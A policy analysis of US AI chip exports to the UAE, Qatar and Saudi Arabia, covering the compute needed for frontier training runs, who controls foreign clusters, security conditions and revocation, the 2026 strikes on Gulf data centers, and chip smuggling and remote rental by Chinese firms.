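A GB300 draws up to 1.4 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis estimates 2.12 kilowatts per chip, including its share of ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. At that rate, a cluster of 35,000 needs about 74 megawatts, one of 100,000 needs 212 megawatts, and Qatar's full quota of 300,000 would need 636 megawatts. The 500 megawatts that the UAE expects to have online in Abu Dhabi this year could supply about 236,000 GB300s. If one developer had all of them, it could complete a training run of Astra's size in 46 days.

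The energy for a given run does not depend on the size of the cluster, since a bigger one draws more power for less time. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 59 gigawatt-hours and 28 million chip-hours. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 chip-hour costs $2.31 for a very large cloud company that owns the chips and $5.00 for a customer who rents them, so the run would cost between $64 million and $139 million. A run of Astra's size would cost between $600 million and $1.3 billion. Gulf governments can afford both, so money is not what keeps them out of frontier development.

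### Why developers need far more chips than one training run takes

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using computing power equal to about 1.19 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the comparison, about 615,000. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so G42's 35,000 chips equal roughly 89,000 H100s, and 100,000 GB300s equal about 253,000. The 35,000 chips would give G42 about as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, but even 100,000 would fall well short of what OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

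Serving customers accounts for part of the difference. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between serving users and research. Most of the research computing goes to small-scale experiments, tests of which methods still work at larger scale, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company decides not to release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The shares at Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3 and 22.6 percent.

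These shares affect how large a model an exported cluster can train. If a Gulf developer kept all 35,000 chips for research and, like OpenAI, gave a tenth of their time to final runs, those runs could total about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in a year. With 100,000 chips, the total would be 3.2 × 10^26, a third of the estimate for Astra. Even at MiniMax's higher share, 100,000 chips would reach only about 7 × 10^26. To produce one model of Astra's size each year at OpenAI's share, a developer would need roughly 300,000 GB300s for research alone, as many chips as the entire Qatari quota, and more to serve customers.

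A follower may need less experimentation than a leader because it can copy what has already worked. It can pick up ideas from publications and rumors, study a leading model's behavior, or train on that model's answers. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax, whose final runs took the largest share, was also the company Anthropic accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and they consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

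MiniMax also shows how little hardware a capable follower needs. It spent $141 million on research computing in a year, enough to rent about 3,200 GB300s for a year at today's retail price. G42's approval covers eleven times as many. The Gulf already had enough chips to produce a company like MiniMax before the 2025 approvals but did not, so chips alone are not enough to create a developer.

### What chips do not supply

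Frontier companies also have secret methods, data that they paid specialists to write or check, and researchers who have trained several generations of models. Nesov guesses that improvements in methods in 2026 let a developer reach the same result with about a third of the operations. If so, a company without those improvements would need 35,000 chips to match what a company with them could do with about 12,000.

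Woodward and Rogoyski treat control over skilled people as a separate obstacle for countries that want to train frontier models, alongside the cost of keeping up with the leaders. They also cite an opposing view from a Google memo leaked in 2023, that the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning nothing fundamental stops a newcomer from catching up. Methods do leak, and researchers change employers. But a newcomer that relies on leaks stays behind the companies it copies, and it needs people who can tell which rumored methods work.

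Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Cloud companies, advertising systems and many other businesses used the rest. Some of these businesses had more chips than a new frontier developer would need, but most of those did not become frontier developers.

### What Gulf institutions have trained

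Emirati and Saudi institutions have been training language models since before the 2025 approvals. The table lists four they built from scratch, with the sizes their developers reported. The number of operations is calculated from the standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word). The last column shows how long the same training would take on 35,000 GB300s running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

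| Model | Developer | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Time on 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais (2023) | G42 and MBZUAI, UAE, with Cerebras | 13 billion | 395 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 15 minutes |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 30 hours |
| ALLaM 7B (2024) | Saudi Data and AI Authority | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 | 2 hours |
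| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI, UAE | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5 × 10^24 | 40 hours |

When the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, the model led a widely used ranking of open models. Training it took about a fifth of the operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the best model at the time. Neither Falcon 180B nor Jais, an Arabic and English model, needed a large cluster in the UAE. The institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s that it rented from Amazon's cloud, and Jais was trained on a machine in California that the American company Cerebras had built for G42.

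The gap has since widened. K2-V2, from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, took more operations to train than Falcon did, but Astra took an estimated 190 times as many as K2-V2, or slightly fewer. A successor trained with ten times as many operations as K2-V2 would still have only about a twentieth of Astra's training. None of the seven models with the highest estimates comes from a Gulf developer. Gulf developers have also fallen behind in open-weight models, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights as K2-V2.

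Gulf institutions have also built on models that other companies trained. The Saudi authority made its larger ALLaM models by continuing to train Meta's Llama 2, and the Saudi company Humain has since taken over ALLaM. In September 2025, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning built from an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Someone worried about exports can argue that Emirati teams have shown they can run large training jobs and that a shortage of chips held them back. A defender of exports can answer that none of these models took even 10^25 operations to train, that the teams could rent chips throughout, and that the real limit was people and methods. This record doesn't settle which is right, because chips and experience were scarce at the same time. Either way, Abu Dhabi has more to build on than most buyers would, and the hardware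 it may now import exceeds anything these projects used.

### Clusters for serving and clusters for training

A training cluster differs from one that only runs models mainly in its network, since the same chips can do both jobs. Each GB300 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with the other 71 in its rack, but its connection to other racks carries 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes, a second. A company that serves customers can use each rack independently, since one rack's 20 terabytes of memory could hold about seven copies of Kimi K3's weights at one byte per weight. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict huge quantities of text, and every rack has to exchange results with the others after each adjustment of the weights. The whole building therefore needs fast switches and cables, as well as enough storage to save the model's state in case a chip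 fails.

An operator that bought this network from the start can switch from serving to training by changing its software, if it is willing to turn customers away. An operator that saved money by not buying it would have to add it later, which is expensive but much easier than obtaining the chips. Chips scattered over many small sites are harder to convert. Developers can spread one training run over several sites, and Epoch AI mentions this as one way they could keep increasing computation if runs stop getting longer. But slow links between sites reduce the share of peak performance that the chips achieve.

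### Reinforcement learning and AI research

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan describes this as the stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is the same work as answering customers. The machines doing it need an updated copy of the weights from time to time but do not have to exchange results after every step, so a cluster with a modest network can do much of this work. Its efficiency is low by the formula's measure, and Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent of peak. At 10 percent, 35,000 GB300s would need 132 days for 10^26 operations.

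Reinforcement learning also lets a buyer skip pretraining, the stage that most needs a large training cluster. The buyer can download an open-weight model and improve it, as the makers of K2 Think did. The result depends heavily on the quality of the downloaded model, and the buyer relies on someone else to publish the next one. But this approach can produce a strong model for a particular purpose on a cluster that its owner bought, licensed and described as a serving cluster.

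AI systems that do research make it even harder to tell model development from ordinary use. A model that designs experiments, writes the code and reads the results runs like any other model, so a cluster full of such agents looks to an outsider like one serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates its computing power. If agents can replace researchers, a buyer with many chips but few experts could overcome some of its disadvantage.

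How much AI speeds up AI research is uncertain even to people with inside access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also had METR withhold most of the evidence that METR found most informative. To get any speedup, a foreign chip buyer would first need a model good enough to do the research, and the best ones belong to American companies, which can refuse to serve that buyer.

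### When an export creates a frontier developer

An export can create a new frontier developer only if the recipient controls how the chips are used and keeps most of them for its own research. In late 2026, the recipient would need several hundred thousand GB300s to match the largest training runs, or perhaps 100,000 if it copies well and aims for the level of most Claude models. It would also need a fast network connecting most of the chips, several hundred megawatts of power at one site, and a team that has already trained large models. G42, approved for 35,000 chips, meets some of these conditions, and QAI, approved for 100,000, may meet others. Neither approval is large enough by itself for its recipient to match OpenAI or Anthropic.

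The recipient would also have to keep buying chips to stay near the frontier. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If the largest runs keep that pace, a cluster that needs 109 days for the largest run of 2026 would need about 15 months for the largest run of 2027. Training for longer is a poor substitute for more chips. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs could stop getting longer around 2027, because a run that goes on too long finishes with outdated chips and methods. A single large export would therefore keep the recipient near the frontier for about a year.

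More often, an export adds a customer, such as a bank, ministry or local cloud company that runs American or open-weight models on its chips without becoming a competitor. In other cases, the chips give an existing developer more computing power. SemiAnalysis expected American cloud companies, or firms working closely with them, to operate most of the Gulf's new capacity. The 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster is for OpenAI. At 2.12 kilowatts per chip, it could hold about 470,000 GB300s, roughly as much computing power as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI trains models on the cluster, the export will strengthen an American company, although the chips will be in Abu Dhabi.

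## Who controls a cluster on foreign soil

Any cluster abroad has an owner, an operator, a host state and a chip supplier, and one company may fill more than one of these roles. OpenAI may run the cluster in Abu Dhabi, but G42 is paying for it, the UAE governs the land and Nvidia supplies the chips. The US government keeps the most control after delivery when the operator is American, because the operator decides hour to hour who uses the chips and an American company has to obey US orders. But an American operator cannot stop the host state from seizing the cluster or an enemy from bombing it.

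### What each position can do

The operator has the most day-to-day control over a cluster. It accepts customers, checks their identities and assigns them chips. It also keeps the usage records and can refuse a job or stop one that is running. How much of the work it sees depends on what it sells. An operator that sells answers from a model can read the requests, while one that rents out whole machines sees only running time, power use and network traffic, and has to infer from these whether a customer is training a model.

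A cluster's owner chooses the operator and can replace it when the contract ends. If the contract leaves customers and records to the operator, the owner may have no right to information about either. Often one company owns the building and another owns the chips inside. The building's owner controls the doors, electricity and cooling, so it can shut down the chips even though it has no right to use them.

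The host state makes the law for everyone on the site. Without a contract, it can demand records, deny visas to foreign engineers, cut off the electricity or seize the equipment. It has less power over companies abroad, which may hold the passwords and make the spare parts.

The supplier can withhold repairs, parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. It normally cannot see who is using the chips or stop a job, unless it has built such controls into them.

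Washington acts through whichever of these parties answers to US law. That always includes Nvidia, and it may include the operator and the owner.

### Four Gulf partnerships compared

*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares four partnerships between American and Gulf companies. It draws on public documents and gives no scores, but the comparison amounts to a ranking by US operational control. The table shows the partnerships as of October 2025.

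| Partnership | Who runs the computing | Who controls the site | Security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Microsoft | G42 | Binding contract between the two companies |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI, Oracle and other US companies (expected) | G42 | General partnership between the governments; no contract like Microsoft's |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon runs the cloud; Humain builds and runs language models | Not disclosed | None disclosed |
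| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None disclosed |

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement binds only two companies, Microsoft and G42. They negotiated it with input from the US and Emirati governments when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. G42 has to screen its customers and exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, it can face financial penalties, and Microsoft can go to arbitration in London instead of the Emirati courts.

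The contract has limits as an instrument of US policy. Neither Microsoft nor G42 has published the text, but it appears to cover only the cloud that Microsoft runs, which leaves out G42's projects on other technology. Microsoft would also have to bring any claim under the contract, and it is a shareholder in G42 and wants G42's business.

At the other end of the ranking, Humain would own and run the whole Nvidia cluster. Chavez thought this arrangement carried the highest risk that Saudi and American aims would diverge. When the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain a month later, it attached security requirements, but Humain itself has to carry them out.

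### An American operator or a national company

The Qatar deal includes both arrangements, with up to 200,000 chips for data centers that US companies operate and up to 100,000 for QAI. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes one set of security requirements for the whole deal, so the two parts differ mainly in who applies them and whom Washington can hold responsible.

| | US company operates | National AI company operates |
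|---|---|---|
| Choosing customers | The US company, within license terms and local law | The national company, within the same limits |
| Usage records | The US company holds them, and US authorities can demand them from its head office | The national company holds them and shares what its agreements require |
| Stopping a job | The US company can do it at once, including on Washington's orders | The national company decides; Washington can threaten to withhold later chips |
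| Replacing the operator | The owner may be able to when the contract ends | The government can change the management of a company it controls |
| A break between the governments | US companies and their customers can lose the capacity | The host keeps a cluster its own company already runs |

The American operator gives Washington more control on the first three points. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, also judged the risks more limited if US companies ran the data centers, CNN reported in May 2025 (Gunia, *Will ‘massive’ Gulf deals cement the US lead*). Winter-Levy warned that chips sent directly to Saudi and Emirati companies without safeguards could end up in work such as autonomous weapons research.

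However, the phrase "operated by U.S. companies" does not specify the customers. An American operator in Qatar could rent most of its machines to QAI or Qatari ministries. The operator could still refuse a suspicious customer or hand over its records, but most of the computing power would serve Qatar.

American companies in Abu Dhabi will depend on an Emirati company for the building. G42 funds Stargate UAE, and its subsidiary Khazna probably designs and builds the site, according to Chavez. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* describes American customers who will use and resell computing power from a G42 facility. OpenAI or Oracle could lock out a user there, but G42 could cut the electricity to both companies.

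The US government has treated a company's nationality as important when approving chip exports. In October 2025 it cleared exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle but left out G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 replied that it had the security measures to own the chips as well as house them. The government approved 35,000 chips for G42 the following month.

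Under the preliminary US-UAE agreement, American companies would have received four-fifths of the chips sent to the UAE each year. The July 2026 exemption sets no such share. Unless an unpublished agreement sets one, the share of chips that American companies operate could fall without any new decision by the US government.

### What the security conditions require

The US government has published only the general topics of its security conditions for the Gulf, such as remote access and customer screening. Chavez expected the UAE and Saudi licenses to also ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logs to be kept, and allow US officials to inspect. Because the final terms are not public, outsiders cannot tell whether the US obtained those inspection rights.

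G42 has offered more than the published terms require. In February 2026 it announced it would build monitoring, location checks and cryptographic tracking into its data centers, according to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. The location checks should show whether a chip is still where G42 installed it, and the tracking is meant to make it hard to swap or misreport chips.

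Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that a system G42 had volunteered to adopt could give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to the company's clusters. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reported the testimony and quoted G42's more cautious description of "its intent to develop and implement" the system. G42 would run the machines that produce the data, so US officials would need an independent way to check those data before relying on them, and even accurate data would not by themselves let Washington stop a job running on the clusters.

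CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes a visit to a G42 data center, where G42 and Microsoft representatives said the physical security controls matched typical US commercial standards. The visitors found nothing to contradict this, but they doubted whether commercial standards would be enough in any country, including the United States, as AI systems become more capable and governments try harder to break in.

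### Becoming a US company by April 6, 2027

The Federal Register notice gives G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027, to "become U.S. companies" or apply again for license-free status. The American companies on the approved list for the UAE have no such deadline.

The notice does not define "US company". G42 could register a new company in the United States, move its headquarters there, or sell more than half its shares to Americans. Registration alone might change little about who makes the decisions. An American subsidiary with an Emirati parent would still count as Emirati under the ultimate-parent test that BIS uses for Chinese companies, but BIS has not said that it will apply the test to G42.

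Even a completed sale might not be enough for G42 to keep its status. The explanation that precedes the legal text implies that G42 could keep it without applying once it had become American, but the legal text mentions only the expiry date and a notice from BIS. On that wording, BIS would still have to act before April 6 for the permission to continue.

By early September 2026, G42 had not decided whether to sell shares to American buyers. In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By September, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to create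 a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks.

G42 has American investors, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, and a small American business, but neither gives Americans control of the company. Its subsidiary Core42 took 20 megawatts of capacity in a Minneapolis data center in May, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026).

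An American majority owner could appoint G42's managers, and US courts could order that owner to produce records. BIS can remove American companies from the list too, so TNW goes too far when it argues that American ownership would convert "a licence into a property right". Ownership might free G42 from the expiry date, but how much it would change in practice depends on who runs the company afterward. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the data centers would remain in the UAE.

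If the permission lapses, nothing in the notice requires G42 and Core42 to return or switch off the chips they already have.

### Audits, revocation and the next generation of chips

Once the chips are running, the US government can inspect them, withdraw permission for further shipments, or block sales of newer chips. Inspection comes first, because officials need to know that something is wrong before they can respond.

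BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the Emirati authorities. An officer can count machines if the host lets them in, but a count does not show what the machines are computing. Chavez found that no US agency was responsible for monitoring how foreign sites use exported AI technology. Hundreds of thousands of chips a year would also require far more inspections and record checks.

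Chavez describes a risk called drift. An operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, expands the power supply and puts up another building. Each step looks minor and seems to comply with the rules. After several rounds, the site is much larger than the one US officials assessed, and nobody has reviewed it as a whole. The UAE exemption makes this easier, since approved recipients no longer have to apply for each addition.

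Revoking a license stops chips that have not yet shipped, but it does not affect chips already installed unless an American company runs them and the US government orders it to cut off users. Chavez also points out that revocation is financially expensive and politically difficult, and that it comes only after the damage is done. Officials who have just celebrated a deal worth tens of billions of dollars have good reason to hesitate to cancel it.

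The effect of revocation also shrinks with every delivery. Suppose QAI's 100,000 chips arrive in three equal lots. After the first, Washington can still withhold two-thirds of the chips. After the third, it has nothing left to withhold under this deal, and its influence depends on whether QAI wants another deal.

Most buyers will want more chips. The following example shows why, and what a buyer keeps if the United States refuses to supply them. It assumes that QAI has 100,000 GB300s in one well-connected cluster, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, and that the United States cuts off all new chips and spare parts. It also assumes that a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, and that the world's largest training runs continue to grow 4.3-fold a year.

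| Years after the cutoff | Chips still working | Time to train with 10^26 operations | Time to match the largest training run of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 12 days | 109 days |
| 1 | 90,000 | 13 days | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 81,000 | 14 days | 6.8 years |
| 3 | 73,000 | 16 days | 32 years |

Without new parts, a government that wants to compete with OpenAI would fall behind within about a year, so it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. But even after three years without them, the cluster could still, in a little over two weeks, complete a training run as large as those behind most of the Claude models of 2026. If its owner learned better training methods in the meantime, the resulting model would be better than those Claude models.

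Refusing to supply new chips works well if Washington wants to stop a rival from competing at the frontier, but it does little to stop a government from using a model of 2026 quality for surveillance or weapons research, which could continue for years.

G42's behavior is evidence that the prospect of more chips influences a buyer. During the years it sought American technology, G42 removed its Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies and offered to let Washington monitor its clusters. It is now considering giving up Emirati control. The UAE's military and financial ties with the United States may explain part of this. G42 also made these concessions while it still wanted many more chips than it had, so they do not show how a buyer would behave once it had enough.

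### Host-state law and seizure

American export law still applies to chips after they go abroad, but the host state controls the police. License conditions bind the companies but not a court in Abu Dhabi or Doha. Chavez warns that a host's sovereignty over the buildings and machines may ultimately override US influence unless the parties agree on clear legal terms first.

An American company that operates a cluster abroad is subject to both US and local law. Since 2018, the US CLOUD Act has let American authorities use warrants and other legal orders to obtain data that a US provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. The host government can demand the same data from the provider's local staff. If Washington ordered an operator to cut off a Qatari ministry and Qatar ordered it to continue, the company would have to disobey one of them. Its parent company and most of its business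 are in the United States, but its engineers in Qatar would face the Qatari police.

Host states have begun to set their own terms. Chavez cites Bleu, a French cloud venture with Microsoft, and the partnership between Google Cloud and Germany's T-Systems. Both respond to demands that American technology operate under local jurisdiction, with limits on foreign access to data. Such terms can leave Washington knowing less about a data center, even when the host is a close ally and nobody has broken a rule.

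In the extreme case, a state could seize an American-run cluster. It would get working chips, but perhaps not the customers' data, if the operator had encrypted it and kept the keys elsewhere. The state would need engineers to erase the machines, install new software and restart the network, but it could then use the cluster for years at roughly the performance in the table.

A host state that seized an American cluster would lose its supply of American chips, and probably its American cloud companies and much of its military cooperation with Washington. It has the most to lose while large deliveries are still to come. It has less to lose if the United States has already cut it off, so an embargo meant to punish a host could also remove its main reason not to seize the American clusters on its territory.

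A host state can benefit from this position without seizing anything. Winter-Levy told Gunia that a large amount of US computing power in the Gulf could give governments there "some significant degree of leverage" over American companies and US foreign policy. If OpenAI came to rely on Stargate UAE, a delayed permit or a dispute over electricity prices would be a serious concern for the US government.

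Chavez sees a similar problem with Gulf investment in American AI companies, which may avoid positions on human rights or regulation that could cost them funding. A cluster that QAI owns and runs gives Qatar less influence over American companies, because OpenAI or Microsoft would lose little if it were shut down. So when American companies run a cluster, Washington has more control over how the chips are used, but the companies have more to lose in a dispute with the host country.

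### The strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026

War began in February 2026 when the United States started bombing Iran. In early March, Iranian drones "directly struck" two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to a company statement in Fortune (2026). The sites suffered structural damage and lost power.

Cloud companies divide each region into several zones so that one can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time and impaired one in Bahrain. Fire and water added to the damage. Customers whose backup plans assumed that only one zone would fail had outages.

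At the end of April, Amazon still expected the repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Amazon advised customers to move what they could to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. Tom's Hardware reported that drones and missiles had hit the sites several times, and that the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, although some still ran normally.

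These were ordinary commercial cloud sites, and the reports do not say whether they lost any advanced AI chips. Iran also threatened the AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In April, TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) described a video in which an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards promised the site's "complete and utter annihilation". w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reported that Iran would act on the threat if the US attacked Iranian power plants. The threat had not stopped construction by May, when the first 200 megawatts were nearly ready.

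A large AI cluster would be harder to replace than the sites Amazon lost. Amazon's customers could move to data centers in other countries, because most applications need only a small number of ordinary machines. A developer training a model on 100,000 chips could save its work elsewhere, but it would need another 100,000 chips to continue, and demand for chips already exceeds supply. Spreading the chips over several countries would reduce the danger but make them less efficient for training.

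Changing a cluster's owner or operator would not remove the risk of attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", and w.media's list includes the American companies Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as well as the Emirati company G42.

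## How exported computing power reaches users Washington did not approve

A company that cannot get a license for American chips can still buy smuggled chips, or rent chips over a network from a data center that acquired them legally. Chinese companies have done both.

Nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled chip once it is running there. A rented chip stays in Malaysia or Japan, and its operator can end the contract, under US pressure if necessary. But the customer can download the model's weights once training is finished, so cutting it off works only if the operator acts before then.

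### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border or change hands. When a company in Beijing rents a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and only instructions, data and results travel. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. BIS also did not count letting a foreigner use a program on an American server as an export if the user could not download it.

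When the chip controls began in 2022, these opinions still stood. A Chinese company could therefore rent access to chips it could not buy, under both the Biden and Trump administrations. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling a Senate committee on December 3 that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole. He also saw "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. A renter can run roughly the same computations as an owner, but it depends on an operator who can cut off its access.

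### How much computing power each route supplies

Successful smuggling usually goes unrecorded, so estimates rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI therefore gives a wide range for the chips smuggled into China through 2025, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The low end is more than three times the computing power that the Commerce Department approved for G42, and the high end is more than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. Many separate buyers probably hold these chips, so the total does not show how large a model any one of them could train.

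Criminal cases suggest how large a single operation can be. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If we assume for illustration that a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, that sum would buy 50,000 chips. If the allegations are true, one group moved more chips than G42 received permission to buy.

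The newest estimates of the American computing power that China rents come from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative whose December 2026 report Rogelberg describes. The center found that about 13 percent of this computing power is in the United States and the rest is in other countries. ByteDance, the Chinese developer of TikTok, rents most of the US share. The center estimates that ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The table shows what that range means for training if the chips are as fast as GB300s, run at 40 percent of their peak speed and form one cluster.

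| Estimate of ByteDance's US rentals | Chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | 116 days |
| Central | 60,000 | 19 days |
| High | 200,000 | 6 days |

If 60,000 chips make up most of a 13 percent share of the chips China rents worldwide, the total is at least 460,000. That would be over 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is within the range of estimates for smuggled computing power and close to Anthropic's total computing power at the end of 2025. This result depends on the central estimate for ByteDance, which could be too high by a factor of six or too low by a factor of three.

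Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on computing in US data centers to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the center's figure. At a retail price of $5 per chip-hour, renting 60,000 chips would cost about $2.6 billion a year, and even 200,000 would cost less than $9 billion. SemiAnalysis may be counting multi-year contracts, or buildings as well as chips.

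ByteDance may use some of its American rentals to serve TikTok's US users rather than to build Chinese AI models, since it still owns 19.9 percent of the app's US business. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment, which thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because US intelligence agencies can collect more intelligence inside the United States.

### The Megaspeed case

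Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, openly rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story. That business needed no US license before November 2026. US officials suspect that Megaspeed also smuggled Nvidia chips to China.

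Rogelberg puts the value of the chips that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting at $7.5 billion or more. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and adds that some of the chips may have gone to China. The $12 billion is a total for purchases, so it would also include any chips that stayed in Malaysia and served customers legally. Both figures come from the press, and no court or agency has published either as a finding.

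The Commerce and Justice Departments gave their own account of the Megaspeed investigation on November 16, 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the next month. US agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The two departments promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

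Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers, and stressed that it was not about espionage, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that Singapore's police found no offense but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to Singapore. Investigations continue. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

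On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, which restricts companies' access to American technology. They now need a license for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that a diversion had occurred. The listing is a precaution and does not establish what happened to the chips Megaspeed already had.

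Seventeen months passed between Nvidia's decision to stop selling and the listing. Nvidia's list bound only Nvidia, so no official blacklist stopped other suppliers from selling during that time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay reflects diplomacy more than how quickly BIS can detect a suspicious buyer.

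### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts the chips through the license requirement for data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. It does not declare renting to be an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its older opinions without fully reversing them.

The control covers both direct and indirect access, and it applies to American chips inside foreign-made machines. If a data center takes on customers subject to the control after receiving its chips, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must obtain the license. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can still approve a Chinese customer.

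The 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could divide one customer's chips among several buildings and stay below the limit at each. Sites that work together on a single large training run would probably count as linked because they must constantly exchange results, but sites that only answer separate requests may not.

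Commercial recommender systems are exempt. They choose which video a social media user sees next or which product a shopper sees first, and BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. They also account for much of what companies like ByteDance do with their chips.

Data centers that already served customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue doing so. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". The threat matters much more to an operator that plans to expand than to one that already has all the chips it wants.

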